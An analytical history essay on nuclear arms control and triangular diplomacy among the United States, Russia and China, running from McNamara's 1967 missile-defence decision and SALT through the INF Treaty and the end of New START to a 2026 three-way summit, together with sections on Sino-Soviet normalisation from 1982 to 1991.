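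Three powers can all have such a force at once, but each power's weapons must be able to survive a joint attack by the other two and get through missile defences to their targets.

### Missile defence and China

McNamara opposed building a missile defence against the Soviet Union. The U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) records the speech in which he argued that the Soviets would build enough missiles to cancel it out. But the Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow, and the Joint Chiefs and many members of Congress wanted an American one, so McNamara ended the speech by announcing a "thin" system against China. *The Wrong Race* (1967), a newspaper editorial, puts its cost at $5 billion and quotes his warning that pressure would grow to expand it into a "heavy" system against the Soviet Union.

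China's first missile able to reach the United States was still fourteen years away. Rostow (1967), in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson*, had told the president seven weeks before the speech that the Chinese were extremely cautious and that American retaliatory power would deter them. Burr (2000), in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago*, explains that McNamara chose China as the justification because it avoided provoking Moscow and let the Joint Chiefs keep hoping for a bigger system later. British officials recognized this as a pretext, and Denis Healey, the defence minister, told McNamara privately that the system could still speed up the Soviet-American arms race.

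Nixon moved the planned sites away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard. When he announced it on 14 March 1969, the day before Mao complained of isolation, he put China first among its purposes. His advisers were less sure. According to the minutes in *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XXXIV*, the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, told a National Security Council meeting that month that a smaller system protecting only missiles or command posts would have no capability against China. He also remarked that the public statement put China first. Nixon began with two missile bases. Burr finds from Nixon's handwritten notes that the Soviet threat persuaded him most, and that the argument about China did not convince Kissinger.

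The justification also became a problem for diplomacy. On 16 January 1970 Laurence Lynn, an aide to Kissinger, warned that "too much hammering on the Chinese threat" could harm efforts to open a dialogue with Beijing. The American and Chinese ambassadors met in Warsaw four days later.

Nixon doubted that the superpowers could give up missile defence while China was building missiles. In the White House's *Press Conference No. 4* (1969), he said that Soviet radars now faced China too, and that neither country would want to be left "naked against a potential Chinese Communist threat".

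He was wrong about that. At the arms talks in November 1969, Semenov, the chief Soviet delegate, said that even a thin defence might grow into one that made a first strike possible. The following year the Americans proposed limiting each side to defending its capital. Kissinger apparently expected a refusal, but Moscow agreed, and he and Nixon then spent a year trying to get more sites. Congress refused to pay for a nationwide system. In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed a treaty that allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, and in 1974 they reduced this to one site. China's long-range missiles were still years away, so little was lost by giving up a defence against them.

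The treaty greatly benefited countries with small nuclear forces, though none of them had taken part in the talks. Suppose a defender fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, so each missile has a 9 per cent chance of getting through. A country with four surviving missiles would have a 31 per cent chance of landing at least one, and its enemy would need only eight interceptors. With 1,000 surviving missiles, it would land about 90, even if its enemy had the 2,000 interceptors needed to fire two at each. Without the treaty, a defence too weak to protect either superpower from the other could have made the Chinese, British and French forces nearly useless.

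Moscow kept its missile defences, however. British planners wanted to be able to destroy the city, so Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a system of decoys to help its submarine missiles get through.

### SALT and the nine allied submarines

In the talks on offensive weapons, Soviet negotiators called a weapon strategic if it could hit the other side's territory. That definition covered American aircraft based in Europe and Asia and on carriers, which the negotiators called *forward-based systems*, but not the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe, because they could not reach the United States. The Americans answered that the aircraft were there to defend allies against those same Soviet missiles.

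Moscow also wanted compensation for *third-country forces*, the nuclear weapons of states that were not parties to the talks. On 17 May 1972 Semenov formally stated that the Soviet Union would accept up to 50 missile submarines for the United States and its NATO allies together, and that if the allies built more, it would have the right to build more too. The 50 included nine allied submarines, all that Britain and France had in service or under construction.

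| | Submarines | Missile launchers |
|---|---|---|
| United States in 1972 | 41 | 656 |
| Britain and France, including boats under construction | 9 | 144 |
| Semenov's figure for NATO | 50 | 800 |
| American limit in the agreement | 44 | 710 |
| Soviet limit in the agreement | 62 | 950 |

A week later Smith, his American counterpart, replied that the United States did not accept this reasoning. Semenov repeated the argument on the day of signing. Both governments signed despite the disagreement, and neither statement was part of the agreement. The Soviet limit was higher than the figure for all of NATO, so Soviet officials could regard it as compensation while the Americans could deny that it was.

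The two powers set the aircraft aside in a similar way. The 1972 agreement covered only missiles, so it left out all bombers, wherever they were based. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to a total of 2,400 missiles and long-range bombers. Brezhnev stopped asking for compensation for the forward-based aircraft, and Ford accepted that the Soviet Union would keep its heaviest missiles, which had no American equivalent. SALT II kept to this bargain, though Soviet officials said they would raise the aircraft again in the next round.

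Moscow could give way because Britain and France had few missiles. In the early 1980s they had 162 between them, about 7 per cent of the Vladivostok ceiling.

### 162 missiles and 100 warheads

The same 162 missiles were a much larger obstacle when the talks turned to intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) in 1981, because the two sides were negotiating over hundreds of missiles instead of thousands. NATO planned to station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe in response to the Soviet SS-20. The table gives the main proposals.

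| Date | Proposal | British and French missiles | Soviet missiles in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan: no such American or Soviet missiles anywhere | Not counted | None |
| December 1982 | Yuri Andropov, Brezhnev's successor: the Soviet Union keeps 162 in Europe and NATO cancels the new American ones | Matched one for one | No limit |
| October 1986 | Reagan and Gorbachev at Reykjavik: none in Europe | Not counted | 100 warheads, with 100 allowed on American soil |
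| July 1987 | Gorbachev: none anywhere | Not counted | None |

The figure of 162 came from 64 missiles on British submarines, 80 on French ones and 18 in silos in southern France. Soviet negotiators had a reasonable case for counting them, since Britain and France were both in NATO and their missiles would do the same damage as American ones. The Americans replied that London and Paris kept these weapons as a last resort for themselves, and nobody could count on them to protect West Germany. Washington also could not bargain with weapons it did not own. Accepting the Soviet claim would have given Moscow a right to match all other nuclear powers combined, which at most one power can have under the parity calculation. Counting missiles rather than warheads also favoured Moscow, because 162 SS-20s carried 486 separately targetable warheads.

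The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. At Reykjavik three years later, Gorbachev dropped his demands about British and French missiles. He probably cared more about removing the American Pershing II, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union within minutes. The Soviet Union also had thousands of long-range warheads that it could aim at Britain and France.

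The 100 warheads left in Soviet Asia would have been on about 33 SS-20 missiles. Japan and China, both within range, objected that Europe would become safer while they stayed under threat. The missiles were mobile, so Moscow could have driven them back west in a crisis. American officials also objected that a small permitted force would need a factory, spare parts and trained crews, which could hide a larger force. Under a complete ban, one SS-20 seen anywhere would prove a violation.

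Gorbachev gave up the 100 warheads in an interview that an Indonesian newspaper published on 22 July 1987, saying he was doing so to meet the concerns of Asian countries. The concession fitted his efforts to improve relations with China, but making verification easier may have been as important a reason.

The last third-country force at issue was West Germany's 72 older Pershing missiles, for which the Americans held the nuclear warheads. Moscow wanted them in the treaty, and Washington refused on the same principle as before. On 26 August Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to scrap them once the two superpowers had destroyed their own missiles. This gave Moscow what it wanted without making West Germany a party to the treaty or requiring Washington to concede the principle.

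The treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. Zero was easier to agree on than any other number because nobody had to work out how many missiles would balance another country's.

The INF Treaty eliminated every SS-20 aimed at China, and China gave up nothing in return. Its DF-3, DF-4 and DF-21 missiles were in the banned range, but it had not signed the treaty. This exemption mattered little in 1987 but became important over the next thirty years, as China built most of its missile force within those ranges. The United States left the treaty in 2019, mainly over Russian violations, but President Trump had also complained that China was free to build missiles the United States could not.

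### China's conditions

In June 1982 the Chinese government told a United Nations session on disarmament that it would join talks once the superpowers had stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons and had halved their arsenals. Later in the decade, when Washington and Moscow were discussing halving their long-range weapons, China began to ask for "drastic" reductions instead.

In numbers alone, the superpowers met the original condition long ago. The United States has cut its stockpile by more than four-fifths, from about 23,000 warheads in 1982 to about 3,700 now, and Russia has cut its own by a similar proportion. It is fair to suspect a government that raises its conditions when others come close to meeting them, but neither superpower has stopped improving its weapons, and each still has at least six times as many warheads as China.

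The condition still applies. According to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026), China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, called in October 2026 for the state with the largest arsenal to make "drastic and substantive reductions", but he did not give a figure.

### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, held each country to 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reports that President Putin had offered to keep observing the limits informally for a year. Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

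The United States argues that a treaty with Russia alone no longer makes sense. DiNanno (2026), the State Department's senior arms control official, pointed out in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that New START covered "exactly zero" Chinese weapons, and accused China of using the period of American and Russian restraint to build up. The treaty also left out Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which he said numbered in the thousands. Washington also worries about having to fight both rivals at once, the contingency that Nixon stopped planning for in 1969. But the administration has been inconsistent. Trump said in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone, and in February Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China. Kimball (2026), in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, sees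 Rubio's position as a repeat of Trump's failed attempt in 2020 to make limits with Russia depend on China's participation.

The Russian argument has changed little since Semenov made it. *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (Averre, 2026) quotes Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired general who used to run the Russian defence ministry's treaty department. Buzhinsky thought New START was ideal and wants agreements between equals. If China joins, he says, then Britain, France, India and Pakistan should too. He also objects to opening Russia's whole arsenal to British inspectors in return for access to a few British submarines.

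Averre also reports China's answer, which is that three-way talks are "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" while the other two arsenals are so much larger. Liang adds that China's ambassador urged Washington to accept Putin's offer. An extension would have kept both of the larger arsenals capped without requiring anything of China.

Buzhinsky's remark that each country has its own "object of deterrence" suggests that the parity problem can arise without three mutual enemies. Russia is on good terms with China and does not count its weapons, but it does count British and French weapons (*d*). If the United States wants *a* ≥ *b* + *c* and Russia wants *b* ≥ *a* + *d*, adding the inequalities gives 0 ≥ *c* + *d*, which is impossible while China, Britain or France has any weapons. Neither government has formally demanded such equality, but each wants an allowance to offset weapons that the other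 does not count. In 1972 and 1974, Washington and Moscow could leave such claims unsettled only because the third-country forces were small.

Missile defence is also an issue again. Moscow and Beijing have jointly condemned Golden Dome, Trump's planned defence of the United States. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, expects both to raise it in any talks.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November in the first summit of the three countries' leaders. In a joint declaration, they promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They set no limits on weapons and no timetable for talks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from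 unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

There were two hints that China's position might be shifting. That morning Trump told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if he would cut 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing to do". If his account is right, China has specified how large a cut it wants. Such a cut would leave the United States with about 1,700 warheads, still nearly three times China's total but far below Russia's 4,400, so Washington could hardly agree unless Russia made cuts too. The second hint is that Xi's published remarks left out the usual demand for deep cuts first, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. This is weak evidence of a change, since Li had repeated the demand at the United Nations only a month earlier.

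The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three. But he said the summit might bring a detailed discussion closer, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

Before the summit, Gottemoeller had suggested that the leaders agree on a framework committing them to pursue disarmament talks, without ceilings or dates. The leaders did not go quite that far. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) proposes that the three, with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze avoids arguments about parity because each country keeps what it has. But China, which is still building, would in practice have to stop first and accept a force one-sixth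 the size of the American one.

Semenov's 1972 statement suggests another approach, in which the United States and Russia would accept equal ceilings but reserve the right to exceed them if China passed a stated number of warheads. China would not have to sign anything, and it would have a reason to stay below that number. But China publishes no figures for its arsenal, so Washington and Moscow would have to rely on their own estimates. Moscow would also almost certainly ask for the same right with respect to British and French arsenals.

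## Making peace with one rival: China and the Soviet Union, 1982–1991

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union still had more than forty divisions on China's border, none of them covered by an arms treaty, and China was arming the guerrillas who fought Soviet troops in Afghanistan. The two governments took seven years to make peace after the first Soviet offer, mainly because Deng Xiaoping would not meet a Soviet leader until Soviet troops had begun to leave.

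### Brezhnev's offer and China's price

In a speech in Tashkent on 24 March 1982, Brezhnev called China a socialist country, supported its claim to Taiwan and proposed talks. Washington and Beijing were then quarrelling over arms for Taiwan, and TIME's *Communism* described the speech as a Soviet "China card", an attempt to exploit the quarrel. Radchenko (2012), in *Gorbachev, Not O'Neill, Deserves BRIC Credit*, puts more weight on Soviet weakness. The end of détente, American sanctions and Reagan's rhetoric had shaken the Kremlin. Brezhnev was too senile to fully understand what he was starting, and the speech was a victory for advisers who wanted to reach out to China.

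Other officials carried on as before. In *Entries from diary of CPSU International Department official Anatoly Chernyaev*, Chernyaev (1982) complained in May that a Foreign Ministry official had filled an article for the party's main journal with curses against China, "as if there never was a speech by Brezhnev in Tashkent".

The Chinese government replied that it would judge Moscow by its actions. When talks between deputy foreign ministers opened in October, the Chinese side named three obstacles to normal relations:

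- the Soviet troops on the border and in Mongolia;
- Soviet support for Vietnam's occupation of Cambodia;
- the Soviet occupation of Afghanistan.

Soviet negotiators objected that the three obstacles were preconditions. Deng told Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, that they were real threats, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Excerpts of Talks between Leading Comrades and Foreign Guests* (1982). He wanted the Soviet border force cut to the dozen or so divisions it had under Khrushchev. But he accepted that Moscow could hardly remove all three obstacles at once, and said it could start with one.

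For more than three years, the Soviet Union did not remove any of the obstacles. Gelman (1984) noted that Soviet military pressure around China was still growing while trade and cultural contacts improved. In December 1985, American analysts listed the small steps China had taken without a Soviet concession in return. According to the CIA's *China-USSR* (1985), Chinese officials were calling Soviet leaders "comrade" again, and the two parliaments had exchanged their first delegations in twenty years. Soviet officials said privately that the obstacles were artificial and that China would eventually drop them.

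The analysts also suggested concessions that would require little sacrifice from Moscow. It could recognise China's claim to most of the 700 disputed river islands, or withdraw one or more of its five divisions in Mongolia. They thought neither was very likely at the time. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader that March, offered versions of both seven months later.

### Vladivostok, July 1986

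Gorbachev made his offer in a speech in Vladivostok on 28 July 1986. He said the border could follow the main shipping channel of the Amur, a principle Soviet negotiators had accepted in 1964 but never signed. He was considering withdrawing a substantial part of the Soviet force in Mongolia, which Western experts put at 75,000 men, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Plan Cutbacks in Afghanistan*. Six regiments would leave Afghanistan by the end of the year. This was a smaller concession than it sounded, because three of them were anti-aircraft regiments and the guerrillas had no aircraft.

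Gorbachev offered nothing on Cambodia, and said that much depended on China and Vietnam repairing their own relations. Deng kept pressing him on Cambodia. In October 1985 Deng had sent Gorbachev a private message through Romania's president, Nicolae Ceaușescu, offering to meet if Moscow got the Vietnamese out of Cambodia. In September 1986 he repeated the offer on American television. The historian Li Yinan takes these secret and public signals as evidence that Chinese leaders had genuinely begun to seek better relations. In 1989 Deng told Gorbachev that the Vladivostok speech had moved him to send the private message, but he had sent it nine months before the speech.

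### Withdrawals before the summit

The table shows how much progress Moscow had made by the time Gorbachev arrived in Beijing on 15 May 1989. The figures for the border and Mongolia come mainly from his speech in Beijing and the joint communiqué, both in Novosti Press Agency's *Visit of Mikhail Gorbachev* (1989).

| Obstacle | Soviet action | Position in mid-May 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Withdrew about 100,000 troops from May 1988 | Complete since 15 February |
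| Mongolia | Withdrew one division in 1987, and promised to withdraw three more in 1989–90 | Second withdrawal just starting |
| Border | Promised to cut 200,000 men in the eastern Soviet Union by the end of 1990, including 120,000 in the Far East | Mostly still to come |
| Cambodia | Pressed Vietnam, which promised to leave by the end of September | Still to come |

One obstacle had therefore been removed, and Deng had dates for the others, which was close to what he had told Zia he would accept. But the Soviet border force would remain larger than he wanted. Gorbachev promised to cut 12 divisions, which would still leave far more than 12 in place.

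Deng insisted on actions first because Chinese leaders had heard Soviet assurances before. Kosygin told Zhou in 1969 that Moscow did not want war, but five weeks later China had its missiles on alert. Withdrawing a Soviet division from Mongolia would make China safer even if the talks then failed, because the division could not attack from there until trains brought it back, which satellites would probably detect.

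Deng could give away small courtesies such as "comrade", but a summit was harder to take back, and it was what Moscow most wanted from him. Once he had declared relations normal, he could not offer that again in return for the next withdrawal. *End the past and open up the future*, by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the resulting sequence. The deputy ministers held twelve rounds of talks between October 1982 and June 1988, and ended them once there was visible progress on the obstacles. The foreign ministers then exchanged visits and agreed on a date for Gorbachev to come.

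China's conditions were only part of the reason for the withdrawals. Gorbachev wanted to leave Afghanistan because his army was losing men there without winning, and his economy could not support the forces he had inherited. Zubok (2017), in *The Soviet Union and China in the 1980s*, argues that both governments' plans for reform and modernization mattered more than geopolitics. Deng's 1985 announcement that China would cut a million men from its army fits this argument. China's conditions may have affected the order and timing of the Soviet retreat more than its size. Chinese pressure probably made the most difference over Cambodia, where no Soviet army was fighting and Moscow had less reason of its own to hurry.

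### Keeping Washington informed

China's demands suited the United States, which also wanted Soviet troops out of Afghanistan and Vietnamese troops out of Cambodia. CIA analysts thought Chinese leaders kept repeating these demands partly to reassure Washington. In October 1985, China received a Soviet parliamentary delegation while Vice President George Bush was in the country.

Bush, now president, visited Beijing in February 1989, eleven weeks before Gorbachev. In the American record of Bush and Deng's meeting, Deng spent most of an hour explaining why China and the Soviet Union would not return to the alliance of the 1950s. He spoke of lost territory and Soviet encirclement, and said he did not know how many "gifts" Gorbachev would bring. Bush promised to make no decision about the Soviet Union that would benefit the West but harm China. Kissinger had made a similar promise to Zhou in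 1971, when China was the one that feared being left out, but by 1989 each government had some reason to reassure the other.

### Beijing, May 1989

Deng met Gorbachev on 16 May. In the Chinese version of their talk, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Excerpts from the Meeting between Mikhail Gorbachev and Deng Xiaoping* (1989), Deng said that Russia had used unequal treaties to seize more than 1.5 million square kilometres. He told Gorbachev that he did not have to respond, and that China was still willing to settle the border on the basis of those treaties.

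This got around the dispute that had held up talks in 1964 and 1969, when China wanted Moscow to admit that the treaties were unequal. Deng now called them unequal himself and asked for no admission. In the Soviet version, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting between Mikhail Gorbachev and Deng Xiaoping* (1989), Gorbachev replied that he saw this history differently, and that redrawing borders to match the past would cause conflict all over the world. Deng suggested letting the wind blow such questions away. The two men had already shaken hands on normal relations, without the embraces and kisses that communist leaders often exchanged.

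In their communiqué of 18 May, the two governments promised not to use or threaten force against each other. They said their reconciliation was not directed against third countries, and China restated its policy of joining no alliances. They also recorded a disagreement, as China and the United States had done in Shanghai in 1972. China wanted a coalition under Prince Norodom Sihanouk to run Cambodia until elections, while the Soviet Union said Cambodians should decide for themselves.

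Students demanding democracy were on hunger strike in Tiananmen Square throughout the visit. *Notepad of Teimuraz Stepanov-Mamaladze, 16 May 1989* (Stepanov-Mamaladze, 1989) mentions that the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, proposed going to talk to them. Stepanov-Mamaladze wrote "This is a revolution" the next day, when the crowds had put a press conference in doubt.

A border agreement took two more years. The communiqué had called for settling the eastern and western parts together, but on 16 May 1991 the two governments signed an agreement on the eastern part alone. It drew the border along the main river channel and put Zhenbao, where the fighting had started in 1969, on the Chinese side. It left out the islands near Khabarovsk, which had helped to prevent a treaty in 1964. Russia and China agreed to divide the islands in 2004.

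### Why the triangle lost its force

For less than three weeks after the summit, all three powers were on good terms, a pattern Dittmer calls a *ménage à trois*. On the night of 3–4 June, the Chinese army cleared the protesters from central Beijing, killing at least hundreds of people. The United States suspended arms sales and high-level contacts, and other Western governments also imposed sanctions. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

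Improved Soviet-American relations were probably the main reason the United States was more willing to punish Chinese repression in 1989. American presidents had overlooked it when they wanted help against Moscow. Nixon went to Beijing during the Cultural Revolution, and Carter kept building ties with China in 1979 while Deng was jailing dissidents. By June 1989 the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and the superpowers were destroying their intermediate-range missiles, so punishing China was much less risky. Bush still thought the relationship with China was worth protecting, and in July he secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing.

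The 1989 Tiananmen killings did more than anything else to turn American opinion against China, but they could not have ended the triangle alone, because rivals can take a third power into account without liking it. The Soviet collapse made the triangle's end permanent. If the hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 had succeeded, Washington might soon have wanted China's help again.

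In 1985 the CIA thought Chinese leaders were probably counting on the superpowers to remain rivals for the rest of the decade, which would leave China room to manoeuvre between them. Instead, Gorbachev made peace with both the United States and China within a few years, and China lost much of its value to Washington.

Without a common enemy, Washington and Beijing had less reason to keep their disputes quiet. From 1990 Congress argued every year over whether to end China's normal trading terms. In September 1992 Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Ten years earlier, Reagan had refused to sell Taiwan an advanced fighter and had then promised to reduce arms sales. China had bought Su-27 fighters from Russia, which gave Bush a military argument for the sale. He was also running for re-election, and a factory in Texas made the F-16. Relations survived because trade gave both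 countries a reason to get along that did not depend on Moscow.

### Russia and China to 2026

Russia and China announced a strategic partnership in 1996 and signed a friendship treaty in 2001. In February 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, their leaders declared a friendship with "no limits". Reid writes in *The China-Russia Axis* that China has since supplied chips and drone parts essential to Russia's war, and that its economy is now nearly nine times the size of Russia's. In 1969, the Soviet Union was much stronger than China.

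Xi and Putin met again on 18 November 2026, the day before their summit with Trump in Shenzhen. Xi called the relationship "firm as a mountain", according to Meduza's *Xi calls ties with Russia ‘firm as a mountain’* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi says China-Russia relations bring stability, certainty to turbulent world* (2026) reports that Putin said trade had reached a new high and offered "back-to-back strategic coordination". Leaders would say such things in public whatever they thought in private, but the trade and the military supplies are harder to fake.

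### The "reverse Kissinger"

Some American officials hope to draw Russia away from China, as Nixon and Kissinger once worked with China against the Soviet Union. Shortly before the 2024 election, Trump said of the two countries, "I'm going to have to un-unite them."

The case for trying to draw Russia away from China is that China is the stronger rival and that there is real friction between the two partners. Reid lists much of this friction but rejects the case for trying. China is displacing Russian influence in Central Asia, and its spies seek Russia's military secrets. In private, Russian security officials describe the Chinese as "the enemy". Even a partial success might leave Russia less dependent on China and give Washington one fewer enemy to plan for.

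Pao's scoring shows a difficulty with the plan. The table assumes that the United States starts on hostile terms with both of the others.

| Outcome | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia stays with China | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| Russia befriends the United States and keeps China | −1 | +3 | −1 |
| Russia changes sides | +1 | +1 | −3 |

The United States gains most if Russia changes sides, but Russia has nothing to gain from switching and does best by accepting whatever Washington offers while keeping its Chinese partner. In attempting a "reverse Kissinger", the United States could therefore make large concessions and still leave Russia and China together.

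Reid objects that there is no split to exploit, and that Washington should only try to avoid pushing Russia and China closer together. Even that is difficult, because sanctions have made Russia more dependent on Chinese goods, finance and oil purchases. Andrew Michta, an American professor of strategic studies, warns that courting Moscow could damage trust in NATO, increase China's influence in Europe and make war between the United States and China more likely.

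Trump may no longer be trying to split China and Russia. In *So How Is The Concert of Trump Going?*, Drezner (2026) offers a generous reading of Trump's policy, in which he wants stability among the three great powers, sometimes at the expense of American allies. Charles Kupchan, a former adviser to President Obama, had urged Trump to hold a three-way meeting to restore normal dialogue. When it took place, Fried (2026), a former American diplomat, dismissed the joint statement as thin in *A tale of two meetings* and criticised Trump for courting authoritarian adversaries.

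In Shenzhen, Xi spoke of building up both the partnership with Russia and a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). If he manages both while Washington and Moscow stay at odds, China will be the pivot of the triangle.

Russia's incentives today differ from China's in 1969 in almost every respect:

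| | China in 1969 | Russia in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with its large neighbour | Two border battles in March, another in August, and fear of a nuclear strike | A settled border, a friendship treaty and record trade |
| What it would lose by moving towards Washington | Little, because the alliance was already dead | Possibly its largest trading partner and essential supplies for its war |
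| What it wanted from Washington | Protection from Soviet attack, and concessions on Taiwan | An end to sanctions, and its own terms in Ukraine |
| What Washington would have to give up | Official ties with Taiwan, in stages | Pressure on Russia, and perhaps the trust of European allies |

The Sino-Soviet split was already about ten years old when Kissinger first flew to Beijing. China expected a Soviet attack and was looking for help. Russia would have a similar motive to seek American help only if it came to fear China more than it resents the United States. One sign of that would be Russian troops returning in large numbers to the Chinese border, but since 2022 Russia has sent much of its Far Eastern army to Ukraine.

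## Judging what caused the realignment and who gained

Whether a "reverse Kissinger" could work depends partly on why the original worked. Historians have offered four main explanations for the opening between the United States and China. Each implies a different date for the realignment, so one can check them against the order of events.

| Explanation | When the change should have come |
|---|---|
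| The Soviet threat | Soon after Soviet pressure on China rose, in August 1968 and again in 1969 |
| New American ideas about China | Gradually during the 1960s, starting in Washington |
| The fading of Mao's revolution | After mid-1968, when Mao reined in the student Red Guards |
| Accident and misread signals | At no predictable date |

### The Soviet threat

Kissinger explained the opening to China as a response to Soviet power. Realist scholars, who explain policy mainly by the balance of power, agree. They argue that the Vietnam War had weakened the United States while the Soviet Union was catching up in missiles, and that China feared a Soviet attack, so the United States and China could each use the other as a counterweight. *Constructing the U.S. Rapprochement with China* (Goh, 2004) sets out this case before criticising it.

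The documents support the Chinese half of this. Chen and Wilson date the first sign of change to the autumn of 1968, soon after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, when Beijing agreed unusually quickly to resume the Warsaw talks. In September 1969, a month after the Soviet attack in Xinjiang, the four marshals advised exploiting the superpowers' quarrel.

Later events fit less well. By the spring of 1970 Chinese leaders thought the worst of the danger had passed, and on 1 May Mao told the chief Soviet border negotiator that their countries should fight only with words. Yet late that year, when the danger seemed to be receding, Zhou renewed China's offer, made at the Warsaw talks in February, to receive an American envoy.

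The theory explains Washington's behavior less well. Goh points out that the Sino-Soviet split was publicly apparent by 1962 and asks why the balance of power took so long to have an effect. A realist can explain China's delay by arguing that it needed no protector until Soviet divisions arrived on its border, but this doesn't explain American policy. Kennedy tried to exploit the split in 1963, but he did so by asking Moscow for help against China.

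### American ideas about China

Goh writes that American officials first had to stop seeing China as the more irrational and dangerous of the two communist powers. By the 1960s some middle-ranking officials were arguing that failed economic programmes and the split with the Soviet Union had weakened China. They also thought that arms control would eventually need China's participation and that other countries were losing patience with the policy of isolating it.

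The historian Nancy Bernkopf Tucker, in *Taiwan Expendable?* (2005), finds similar thinking outside the government. In 1965, Nixon told an American diplomat in Taipei that the Nationalists would never return to the mainland and that Washington would have to improve relations with Beijing. Both men knew Nixon's hotel room was bugged. Senate hearings in 1966 introduced the idea of "containment without isolation". Tucker concludes that someone else would almost certainly have gone to China if Nixon had not.

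The timing of Nixon's first steps supports Goh and Tucker. The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Vol. XVII, China, 1969-1972* records that within days of taking office he ordered "every encouragement" for speculation that he wanted a rapprochement. The State Department also reports that the administration limited spy flights over China early in 1969. Nixon therefore already had the idea before the fighting at Zhenbao that March.

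But President Johnson's small gestures toward China had led nowhere, partly because the country was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution. New ideas in Washington explain why Nixon was ready to respond to China and how he could defend doing so at home, but not why Mao wanted to see him.

### Mao's fading revolution

In *Mao's China and the Cold War* (2001), Chen Jian, the co-editor of the Chinese documents, offers a domestic explanation for the realignment. Hostility to the United States had helped Mao mobilise the Chinese for revolution at home. By 1968 the Cultural Revolution had destroyed many of his opponents without creating the society he wanted, and he sent workers and soldiers to take control of the universities. As the revolution lost momentum, he had less use for an American enemy, and a visit from an American president could restore some of his prestige.

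The date fits, because in October 1968 Mao told Albania's defence minister that students had led the revolution until the first half of that year but had since fallen behind. But in the same conversation he said that every factory, school and government office must go through reforms, and he suggested cutting the Foreign Ministry by 90 per cent. These remarks do not suggest that he had given up on revolution or was planning a diplomatic campaign.

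Chen's argument also does not explain why Mao chose Washington. A leader who no longer needed a foreign enemy could have made peace with Moscow instead, so any explanation of the choice has to include the Soviet threat.

### Accident

Lüthi thinks that none of the three governments had a settled policy in 1969, and he gives examples of how much depended on chance. In January Mao had Chinese newspapers print Nixon's inaugural address, which called for negotiation. Before the address was printed, Nixon told a press conference that he planned no immediate change in policy towards China, and anti-American propaganda began on the day of publication. In June Senator Mike Mansfield, working with the White House, wrote to Zhou to ask for a meeting. The letter went through Cambodia and took more than five weeks, and Zhou turned him down. Nixon's message through Romania reached Zhou in September only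 because the Romanian prime minister stopped in Beijing on his way to Ho Chi Minh's funeral.

Chance explains the delays in the realignment better than it explains the direction. After each failure, one government or the other tried again, which suggests that both had lasting reasons to do so.

One way to compare the explanations is to imagine the realignment without each cause in turn. Without the Soviet threat, Mao would have had little reason to receive an American president while American troops were in Vietnam and on Taiwan. Without the change in American thinking, Nixon would have had a much harder time at home. Without Ho's funeral, the message would have arrived some weeks later. The fading of the revolution is the hardest cause to judge, because no known document records Mao giving it as a reason. The Soviet threat deserves the most weight in explaining Chinese policy, but it explains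 American policy much less well.

### Did the pivot have leverage?

According to the Taipei Times (2021), Nixon and Kissinger both believed that an opening to China would strengthen their bargaining position with Hanoi and Moscow. By 1972 the United States was the pivot of the triangle, and several agreements followed. Attributing them to that role requires knowing whether they would have happened anyway.

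| Issue | What Washington sought | What it obtained | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Chinese pressure on Hanoi to settle | Some advice from Zhou to Hanoi, but also more Chinese arms for it | Secret talks with Hanoi since August 1969 |
| SALT I | Faster progress and good terms | The agreements of May 1972 | Talks since November 1969, and an outline deal in May 1971 |
| Berlin | Secure access to the western half of the city | A Soviet promise not to impede civilian traffic | Four-power talks since March 1970 |
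| Taiwan | Time to keep its ties with the island | Time, but no Chinese promise to renounce force | American troop cuts across Asia |

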